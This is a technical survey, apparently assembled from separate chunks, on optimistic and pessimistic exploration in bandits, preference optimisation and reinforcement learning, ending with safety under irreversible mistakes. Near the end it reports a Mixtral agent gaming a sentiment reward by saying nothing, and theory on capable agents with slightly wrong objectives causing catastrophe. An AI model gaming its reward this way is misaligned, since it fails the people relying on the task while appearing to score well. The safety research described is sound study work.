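As in the α rule for bandits, a positive α is optimistic and a negative α is pessimistic. (Cen and colleagues keep α positive and write the sign separately.) Online, the agent favours reward functions under which it could do very well, while offline it favours those under which even the best policy earns little. Neither version requires a confidence bound, which is very difficult to compute for a large network.

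Adding 10 to every reward would raise V(r) by 10 without changing the misfit. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration" distribution of answers. The objective then simplifies to one that trains the language model directly:

−Σ log σ(w log z₊ − w log z₋) + αw × (average of log π(y) over calibration answers)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and z₊ and z₋ are the ratios π/π_ref for the preferred and rejected answers in each comparison. The sum is the DPO objective. In the second term, a negative α makes the calibration answers more likely and a positive α makes them less likely.

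Suppose there are only two answers, one new and one familiar. The new answer has won one of their four comparisons, π_ref gives each a probability of 1/2, and w = 1. If the familiar answer is the only calibration answer, the trained model gives the new answer with probability 1/(4 − α), which is 1/2 for α = 2, 1/4 for α = 0 and 1/6 for α = −2. After 100 wins in 400 comparisons, all three probabilities are within 0.2 percentage points of 25%, so the effect of α fades as data accumulate.

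The choice of calibration distribution matters as much as the sign of α. If the distribution gives both answers equal weight, the new answer's probability after four comparisons is (1 − α/2)/(4 − α). Setting α = 2, which is meant to be optimistic, then reduces this probability to zero, while α = −2 raises it to 1/3. The term moves the model away from the calibration distribution when α is positive and towards it when α is negative, which matches optimism and pessimism only if the calibration answers are the familiar ones.

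Cen and colleagues proved that VPO has regret of order √T over T rounds online and a loss of order 1/√N with N comparisons offline, the same rates as in ordinary bandits. Both proofs assume that the true reward is linear in known features. The offline bound also depends on how well the data cover the policy that VPO learns, so it is weaker than a guarantee that only requires the data to cover one good policy. Huang and colleagues proved that offline objectives of this form can't have the stronger guarantee unless the policy class is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. The optimistic version in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* does not need convexity.

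In the offline experiment, Cen and colleagues trained three language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each correct answer with each of three wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while pessimistic VPO's accuracy remained steady.

The online results are less clear. On a summarisation task with an AI judge, optimistic VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher, and VPO did better with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.01. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of training, with new AI feedback between rounds. The table gives its scores on two standard tests of chat quality. The DPO scores come from an earlier study.

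| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, VPO | MT-Bench score, DPO | MT-Bench score, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO's early lead on AlpacaEval disappeared by the second round, and its lead on MT-Bench is small. All these tests compare VPO with methods that lack the extra term, so they don't show how reversing the term's sign would have changed the results.

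### When no reward function in the class is right

A reward model can be wrong in ways that more comparisons won't fix. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy reward models were smaller than the gold model and may have been unable to reproduce it. Neither study separates this error from error caused by limited data.

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong too. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 70%. No reward function fits these preferences, and if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting one gives all three answers the same reward. Methods for general preferences search for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues proved that data covering one good policy is no longer enough for this goal.

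Best-of-n sampling shows how selection magnifies a lasting error. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from π_ref is ε. An answer with probability 3/n appears among n samples more than 95% of the time, but it is rare enough that the model could overrate it by ε√(n/3) without its root-mean-square error exceeding ε. For ε = 0.01 and n = 8,192, the model could overrate the answer by 0.52. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this kind of example to derive a lower bound on the loss from best-of-n that grows in proportion to ε√n.

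The χ² penalty offers some protection because it limits how much an error, whatever its cause, can grow between π_ref's answers and the new policy's. But in Huang and colleagues' theory, w should shrink as 1/√n with n comparisons. Their bound contains a term of order ε²/w, which is harmless if ε shrinks as the data grow. If ε stays at 0.01, the term grows from about 0.01 with 10,000 comparisons to 0.1 with a million, ignoring constants. A developer who suspects a wrong reward class should therefore stop reducing w at some point.

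The same quantity limits an optimistic learner. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, let the reward class be wrong by up to ε on every prompt and answer. Their algorithm fits a reward function, adds the usual exploration bonus plus ε, and samples answers in proportion to π_ref(y) × exp(score/w). Besides the usual cost of learning, its regret over T rounds includes a term of order

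Tε²/w

For ε = 0.05 and w = 0.1, this term is about 0.025 per round. The error is squared because the KL penalty makes the policy change gradually with the rewards, so small errors do little harm. When w is below ε, however, the term exceeds ε. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy under the KL penalty, so it excludes any reward lost by staying close to π_ref.

For decisions with H steps, the term becomes H³Tε²/w. If each word of a 500-word answer counts as a step, with w = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the term is about 1,250 per answer, which exceeds the maximum reward of 500.

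| Guarantee | Stance | Assumption about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pessimistic | Linear in known features |
| Huang and colleagues' χPO | Pessimistic | The class contains the truth |
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | Optimistic | The class contains the truth |
| Cen and colleagues' VPO | Either | Linear in known features |
| Hong and colleagues | Optimistic | The class is wrong by at most a known ε |

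Hong and colleagues suggest that when ε is unknown, one can run copies of the algorithm with different guesses for it, as Foster and colleagues did for contextual bandits. Their agent observes numerical rewards, and they leave learning from comparisons to future work. They also assume that the error is bounded everywhere, and cite evidence that a KL penalty alone can fail when the reward model hugely overrates a few answers.

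## How can one agent use both stances?

An agent can explore optimistically as long as a pessimistic estimate of its reward stays high enough, for example to preserve the reward of an existing policy. This suits the many deployed agents that start from logged data and then keep acting. If the model is wrong, however, even the pessimistic estimate can be too high. In a newer approach, the agent uses hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. It assumes the best about which hypothesis is true and the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

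### From logged data to live decisions

With VPO, the training objective for language models, the developer chooses the stance. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* lets the agent choose instead, for bandits with separate arms. The better stance depends on T, the number of rounds the agent will act for.

Over a short run, a pessimist can't do much worse than the logging policy, which picks arms in the same proportions as the records. Let μ₀ be that policy's average reward, and suppose arm i has m_i of the m records. With high probability, the arm's lower bound is at most e_i = √(2 log(k/δ)/m_i) below its true mean. Then

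value of the pessimist's arm ≥ highest lower bound ≥ average lower bound ≥ μ₀ − W

where both the average lower bound and W, the average of the e_i, weight each arm by its share of the records. The pessimist loses at most W per round compared with the logging policy. An optimist usually does better over a long run, because it tests arms that hardly appear in the data, but it pays for those tests at the start.

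Sentenac and colleagues simulated 20 arms, ten with 200 records each and ten with none. The familiar arms were worth 0.5 and the others 0.25. If we ignore noise, their formula makes an optimist try each unfamiliar arm about 36 times before it prefers a familiar one. That takes about 360 rounds, so in a run of 200 rounds the optimist never stops exploring, while the pessimist loses nothing. In a second version, one unfamiliar arm was worth 0.75. The pessimist never tried it and lost 0.25 per round. The optimist did much better than the pessimist over 2,000 rounds, but still did worse over 200.

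Their algorithm, OTO, chooses between the two stances with a budget. Its benchmark is the pessimist's initial lower bound minus cW, where the designer sets c. In each round the agent adds up

- the current lower bound minus the benchmark, for every optimistic pull so far and the one it is considering
- cW for every pessimistic round so far and every round still to come.

The agent plays the optimistic arm if the total is positive and the pessimistic arm otherwise. Suppose T is 1,000, cW is 0.02 and every optimistic pull has a lower bound 0.2 below the benchmark. The agent starts with a credit of about 20 and uses it up in 90 rounds of exploration. It then stays pessimistic, because the total already includes the credit for later safe rounds. If exploration raises an arm's lower bound above the benchmark, the agent also revalues its earlier pulls of that arm and may never need to stop exploring.

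An agent that knows T therefore explores first and becomes cautious later. If T is unknown, the agent first guesses that T is two rounds, then doubles the guess each time those rounds run out, exploring briefly after each doubling.

When T is known, OTO loses at most (1 + c)W per round compared with the logging policy. Its regret against the best arm is at most the optimistic algorithm's bound plus a term of order k log(k/δ)/(cW). A larger c allows more exploration, and c = 0 gives pure pessimism.

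These bounds are too loose to be of almost any use for the simulations. For 2,000 rounds and c = 0.2, W is about 0.43, so the first bound allows a loss of 0.51 per round when the logging policy earns only 0.5. The extra term in the second bound is about 51,000, but no agent could lose more than 1,000. OTO did far better than the bounds guarantee. It stopped exploring when the unfamiliar arms were poor or time was short, and it never became pessimistic in the long simulation with one excellent arm.

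Sentenac and colleagues also ran a test on advertising records from the company Avazu. Each arm was a model that picks one of ten ads to show, and one of these models had chosen all the logged ads. On held-out logged data, that model's prediction loss was 0.666, worse than the 0.566 to 0.579 of six newer models. On an unbiased sample of ads, its loss was 0.394, better than their 0.640 to 1.063. Picking the model with the best score on logged data consistently earned less than any of the bandit methods. When a better new model was available, pessimism did best over 3,000 rounds and optimism did best over 300,000, and OTO came close to the best method each time.

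OTO doesn't model how arms are related, so errors in such a model can't affect it. But it assumes that each arm's mean reward is the same in the logs and after deployment. If click rates have changed since the logs were collected, the lower bounds and the guarantee relative to the logging policy may no longer hold.

*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends Thompson sampling instead of switching stances. In its example, an optimistic algorithm's performance dropped suddenly when online learning began, and a pessimistic one learned slowly. The argument concerns average regret, so it depends on the prior.

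### Exploring on a budget

OTO's budget follows an earlier idea from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), in which a company wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue. If μ₀ now denotes the mean reward of the default arm and q the fraction the company can afford to lose, the agent's total expected reward after every round t must be at least (1 − q)μ₀t.

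The Conservative UCB algorithm first finds the arm with the highest upper bound. It then adds up the lower bounds for all pulls so far and the proposed pull. If the sum is at least (1 − q)μ₀t, the agent pulls that arm. Otherwise, it plays the default.

Suppose the default is worth 0.5 per pull and q is 10%, so the agent must average at least 0.45. Each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying a new arm with a lower bound of 0 uses 0.45, so the agent needs nine default pulls for each trial. After 900 default pulls and 100 trials, the budget is zero. Suppose the new arm's lower bound then rises to 0.3. The agent now counts the 100 trials as worth 30 instead of 0, which raises the budget to 30. Each further trial uses 0.15, so the agent can run 200 in a row. Once the lower bound passes 0.45, trials add to the budget and the agent no longer needs the default.

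This caution adds a modest amount of regret, of order K/(qμ₀) up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of arms besides the default. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this order. In the example, 1/(qμ₀) is 20. Saving up the whole budget before exploring would multiply the usual regret bound by about 20 instead of adding to it. But any such budget assumes that later rewards can make up for earlier losses, so it doesn't help if a mistake is irreversible.

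This protection can fail if the lower bounds are too high. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same kind of limit to an agent that assumes rewards are linear in known features. In the earlier hospital example, fitting a straight line gave the toxic dose a lower bound of 0.67, although its true value was 0.10. Suppose dose 2, worth 0.5, is the default and the agent must average at least 0.45. The agent would then calculate that each toxic dose adds to its budget. If we ignore noise in the averages, it would give about 1,200 toxic doses before the refitted line's lower bound for that dose fell below 0.45.

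The agent can avoid this by counting the rewards it has actually received. Wu and colleagues do this when an adversary may choose the rewards, provided the default gives a known, constant reward. Before each experiment, the agent checks that it would still meet the limit if it received nothing. The limit then holds whether or not any model is right, but the extra regret rises to order K/(qμ₀)², ignoring logarithms, so the factor of 20 becomes 400. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also places its limit on received rewards.

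Such a limit caps the damage from a wrong model but doesn't correct the model. In Banerjee and Gopalan's two-arm example, the linear model always ranks arm 1, worth 2, above arm 2, worth 3. If arm 2 is the default and q is 10%, the agent must average 2.7, so it can play arm 1 in at most 30% of rounds. This reduces its average loss from 1 per round to 0.3, but the loss continues for as long as the agent runs.

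Even stating the limit is harder in an MDP. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a policy's long-run average reward can be far from what it receives starting from the agent's current state. No learner can guarantee that it will always match the rewards the baseline would actually have received, so the comparison has to use the baseline's expected reward.

### Staying with the baseline where data are thin

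An agent that can't experiment can still use its old policy as a baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) estimates an MDP from the dataset and uses it to build a new policy. If an action has fewer than N records in some state, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records.

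Suppose the baseline chooses A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only C has too few records. If B looks better than A, SPIBB's new policy chooses B 80% of the time and C 20%. PEVI would probably drop C altogether. Laroche and colleagues also call SPIBB pessimistic, but it is cautious because it copies the baseline where records are too few, rather than assigning low values.

SPIBB comes with a proof that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, but the proof needs a very large N. With 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, limiting the shortfall to a tenth of the maximum return with 95% confidence takes an N of about 33 million, before counting any estimated improvement. In experiments, however, SPIBB beat the other methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, over 100,000 repetitions with random datasets. A variant that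 is also allowed to reduce the probability of rare actions was even safer in these tests, though it has no such proof.

An agent can't tell from the number of records that its state description is incomplete. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the records don't show which. A strong drug is worth 0.9 to robust patients and 0.1 to frail ones, and a weak drug is worth 0.8 and 0.5. The doctors can see who is frail, so they give robust patients the strong drug and frail patients the weak one, for an average of 0.7. In the records, the strong drug averages 0.9 and the weak one 0.5, with thousands of cases of each. SPIBB would therefore give everyone the strong drug, and the average would fall to 0.5. When the model class is wrong, SPIBB is safe only if it copies the baseline.

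### Learning which stance works

An agent can also learn which stance to take. In tactical optimism and pessimism (TOP), which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2021, a bandit algorithm chooses how far to adjust the estimated values during training, from a few possible adjustments. The bandit's reward depends on the returns from whole episodes.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a weakness in this feedback. On two simulated robots, Walker and Ant, moderate pessimism helped, but the bandit strategy failed to find it. The adjustment that raises the next episode's return is not necessarily the one that helps the agent learn. The paper's alternative estimates the bias in the values after every training step and adjusts the pessimism accordingly. This method was more stable than TOP's procedure on three other tasks.

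TOP learns from real returns, so it can detect when one stance works badly. But it can only take actions that at least one stance selects. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example, every stance settles on arm 1, so switching between stances doesn't help. TOP also has no baseline to limit its losses.

### Optimism about incomplete hypotheses

An agent can also be optimistic about some unknowns and pessimistic about others. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an agent that faces an adversary. Its algorithm chooses the agent's policy using the plausible dynamics most favourable to the agent, and the adversary's policy using the least favourable. Both choices rely on confidence bounds around a learned model, so both can be wrong if the model class is wrong.

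Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead uses hypotheses that assign each arm a *set* of outcome distributions rather than a single one. In each round, the environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses may depend on the agent's earlier actions. In one example, a patient has three symptoms. Studies show how treatment affects two of them, apart from a few unknown numbers for each patient, but nobody can predict the third. A hypothesis specifies those numbers and makes no prediction about the third symptom.

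The agent keeps the hypotheses that fit its data and plays the arm that achieves

max over hypotheses h, max over arms x, min over distributions P in h(x), of the expected reward under P

The minimum makes the agent pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open, and the first maximum makes it optimistic about which hypothesis is true. The table shows why the agent needs both, using the range of mean rewards that each of two hypotheses allows.

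| | Arm A | Arm B | Best guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4, from A |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7, from B |

The rule picks B, because hypothesis 2 guarantees 0.7. If B then averages 0.1 over many rounds, the data rule out hypothesis 2 and the agent moves to A. An agent optimistic about everything would stay with B, because under hypothesis 1 the expected reward on the next round could always be 0.9. An agent pessimistic about everything would choose A from the start and never find out whether hypothesis 2 was true.

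Regret changes too. If h* is the true hypothesis, regret is

T × [max over x, min over P in h*(x), of the expected reward] − the agent's expected total reward

so the comparison is with the best reward that someone who knew h* could guarantee. If hypothesis 1 is true, that is 0.4 per round, even if B would in fact have paid 0.9 throughout. The standard is higher if several hypotheses are true at once. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must then roughly match the best guarantee that any of the true ones offers.

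An agent can meet this weaker standard and still lose a lot of reward. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example, suppose each hypothesis requires only that arm 1's mean be within 1.75 of 3θ and arm 2's mean within 1.75 of θ. The true means, 2 and 3, now satisfy the hypothesis with θ = 1.25, so the class is no longer wrong. But that hypothesis guarantees a mean of only 2 from arm 1 and −0.5 from arm 2. An agent that always plays arm 1 therefore has zero regret by the new measure, even though it earns 1 less per round on average than it would by playing arm 2.

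Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, when each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the expected outcomes. If the hypotheses use inequalities instead, regret can grow much faster. Kosoy constructed such problems in D dimensions where every agent's regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to general sets of hypotheses and to MDPs. Their algorithm uses an adapted version of the decision-estimation coefficient instead of the max–max–min rule. It makes its forecasts with a simulated betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. Without this bettor, a forecast of 0.9 for an arm with a reward of 0.8 would count as accurate under a hypothesis that specifies only that the reward is at least 0.7.

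For MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps, the new regret bound over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), while the earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds roughly S⁷A, which is 100 million episodes for ten states and ten actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case that a computer can handle in polynomial time, with regret of order √T. The hypotheses are linear, and both the arms and the outcomes fill a ball. Their agent scores arm x by

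min over outcomes y of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)]

where r is the reward and p measures how unlike the agent's past observations the pair is. Among familiar outcomes the agent expects the worst, but p raises the score of unfamiliar ones, which makes the agent explore. The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the regret bound from order T^(2/3) to √T.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes are probabilities over a finite list instead of points in a ball, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which an agent that knows the hypothesis can easily find the best arm, but learning is still computationally hard.

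All these guarantees require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true. This condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, because a hypothesis can leave out whatever the designer doesn't know how to model. Leaving out more makes it more likely that the class contains a true hypothesis, but lowers the reward which that hypothesis guarantees. A hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true, but it guarantees only the reward of the worst outcome.

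## Which stance suits an agent whose mistakes cannot be undone?

Neither stance is enough for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes. An optimistic agent tends to try the fatal action eventually. A pessimistic agent may never discover better actions, and it avoids only the disasters its model class can represent. The strongest results are for agents that can fall back on a trusted mentor or a policy known to be safe. These results still require assumptions about the environment, and how much risk to accept is a matter of judgement.

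### The recovery assumption

The regret guarantees for optimism assume that the agent can recover from mistakes. In a bandit, a bad choice reduces only that round's reward. The theory of UCBVI assumes that each episode starts afresh, and that of UCRL2 assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

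Suppose an agent acts for 1,000 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has never tried two others, X and Y. Y gives 0.9 every time. X leads to a trap, a state that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave.

The optimist rates both unknown actions at 1. If it tries X first, it earns nothing. If it tries Y first, it learns that Y yields 0.9, which is less than the 1 it still expects from X, so it tries X next. Its total reward is at most 0.9. The pessimist rates both unknown actions at 0 and earns 500 from the familiar one, but it never learns that Y would have earned 900.

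No learning rule can avoid irreversible mistakes in every environment. Suppose one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to none, and nothing indicates which is which. However the agent randomizes its first choice, it loses at least half the possible reward on average in one of the two possible environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses such an example to show that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of time steps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves sublinear regret for Thompson sampling only under a recoverability assumption.

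### Optimists that end up in traps

In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) study an agent with a finite list of possible environments, which need not be MDPs. In the deterministic case, the agent picks the environment with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and picks again.

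If the true environment is one of the candidates, the agent eventually acts optimally. With 100 candidates and a discount factor of 0.99, it falls more than 1 short of the optimal value, out of a maximum of 100, on at most about 46,000 steps.

But "optimal" here means the best the agent can do from its current position. In a trap every action is equally bad, so a trapped agent counts as optimal. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that an agent could become optimal by destroying itself. They suggest that the agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment on its list, then choose optimistically among the rest. If X is a trap in some listed environment but Y is in none, this agent tries Y and earns about 900. If each is a trap in at least one, the agent rejects both and does no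 better than the pessimist.

This proposal's proof of optimality holds only if the true environment survives every deletion, which ensures that the most promising remaining environment is at least as promising as the true one. The safety filter works only if some environment on the list predicts the disaster. Otherwise, the agent may choose the fatal action because it looks promising.

### Why endless exploration is dangerous

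An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong version of this standard and a weak version, which requires the value to approach the best only on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that meets the strong version if it plans over a bounded horizon.

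A year later the same researchers proved that meeting the standard is dangerous. The argument of Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, has three premises:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
2. In the true environment, no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.
3. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would destroy the agent with at least a certain probability.

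The first two premises imply that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it jumps off a roof n times to see whether it can fly, and then stops. Another computable environment would have looked the same so far but would give maximal reward forever after one more jump. An agent that stops is not optimal in that environment, which contradicts the first premise. The second premise matters because an agent that already had nearly maximal reward would lose almost nothing by stopping.

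An agent that keeps repeating a dangerous plan will eventually be destroyed. If each attempt destroys it with probability 0.001, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts. According to the theorem, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or the third premise stops being true. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost a great deal of control. This interpretation is a judgement, since the third premise also stops being true if the environment simply becomes safe.

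The first premise is the easiest to reject, since designers don't have to demand optimality in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing at first and starts giving 1 at some unknown time, if it ever does. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent sees only a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever give a reward. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying that action, even though it might miss a large reward.

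Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to it more often when the expected information gain is larger. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling, explored until they fell into traps.

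### A pessimist with a mentor

Mentee explores safely, but it can still enter a trap when acting on its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make those decisions pessimistic too. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of the posterior. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value under any of these models is highest. (This β is not the multiplier in confidence bounds.)

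| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Value of a new action | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value of a familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models, scores the new action at 0.6 and takes it. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three and chooses the familiar action. An agent that averaged over the models would value the new action at 0.86 and take it.

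To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if, under these models, the mentor would get more reward than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that the agent's class of models can represent. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

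1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c comes from a "twin" of that environment, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. It is the twin's prior probability divided by w.

The proof works because no observation can distinguish the twin from the true environment before E happens. With β close enough to 1, the twin always stays among the models the agent considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. Nobody has to tell the agent that E is bad or even describe E.

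The required β can be very close to 1. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995, and β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. If initial data collected under the mentor raise the probability of the true environment to 0.5, β = 0.999975 is enough. But a larger β makes the agent consider more far-fetched models, so it refuses more actions. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

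The agent is also idealised, and a computer could run it only with very simple classes of models. Plaut and colleagues point out that the comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that is already trapped can satisfy it. Protection from traps therefore has to come from the result about unprecedented events, which does not cover events that the mentor causes or that have already happened once.

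### Pessimism when every model is wrong

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in the class, but part of their safety argument holds even if it isn't. Suppose the class pairs every ordinary model with a twin that predicts zero reward after E and has a thousandth of the ordinary model's prior probability. Until E happens, both members of a pair make the same predictions, so the data can't change their ratio, and the twins together hold about 0.1% of the posterior even if every model is wrong. With β = 0.9995, the agent has to include at least one twin, so it still avoids actions it recognises as causing E.

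Safety here requires a model class that can represent the disaster, but the class need not contain the truth. The pessimist in the earlier hospital example lacked this protection because every plausible straight line predicted the best outcome at the toxic dose. Raising β to 0.999 would not have changed its choice.

The guarantee that the agent will match the mentor does not hold in the same way. Suppose every model correctly predicts that the agent's own policy earns 0.5 but wrongly predicts that the mentor would earn 0.4, when the true figure is 0.9. The agent never asks for help, so it never sees the evidence that would correct its models.

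### Staying close to a trusted policy

A KL penalty can also keep an agent close to a trusted policy. But designers usually have only a learned imitation of that policy, such as a language model trained on human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent kept close to the imitation may still act unlike the people it imitates.

Suppose the trusted person would never take a particular action, but the imitation gives it a 1% probability because the situation is new. An agent that always takes the action in that situation has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the imitation and an infinite one from the person. If the action leads to high reward for the rest of the run, the agent adds the 4.6 to its total divergence from the imitation only once.

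The theorem extends this to an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and favours simple ones. Each candidate policy has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward, so past data can't rule the twin out. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and the agent can follow it with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, which happens extremely slowly. Twins protect a pessimistic agent, which avoids whatever they predict will be disastrous, but they do harm here because the agent can copy their behaviour.

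Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral, playing a teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. A budget of 10 lets the agent always do something that the original model would do in one of 22,000 conversations. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

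The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow simple behaviour unlike a human's, but it does not test the theorem itself, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models. A more recent theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), supports a similar conclusion. It gives conditions under which a highly capable agent with a fixed, slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents this and still produces valuable results.

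Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitation of a person, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model of the person assigns to it. The probability left over is the chance that the imitation asks for help. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitation gives it 0, and an agent whose KL divergence from the imitation is finite can never take it. This works only if the leading models include the true one. The method builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which bounds the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking. If the probability falls as t^(−0.4), the bound still allows about 6,600 requests in a million steps. Nobody had a practical version for language models when Cohen and colleagues proposed the pessimistic imitation, and they were reluctant to recommend ensembles as a substitute where catastrophe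 is possible.

### What caution costs

The main objection to caution is that an agent that avoids the unfamiliar learns nothing about it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit, and similar situations have similar rewards.

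Caution is sometimes provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution does not always keep regret low. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 situations, all so unfamiliar that acting might gain 1 each time or lose 999 each time. Always abstaining forgoes 1,000 if acting was good, while a single trial loses 999 if it was bad. When unfamiliarity grows with the number of rounds in this way, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

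The positive result is an algorithm that acts only in situations near those where its existing policy works. It achieves sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution. The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is often false. A doctor who withholds treatment can let a patient die, and a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. In such cases the agent has no safe default.

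An agent that can ask a mentor for help can learn without trying dangerous actions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for such an agent when it knows that its environment is one of finitely many MDPs. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so falling into a trap counts as a loss. Their agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of time steps, T.

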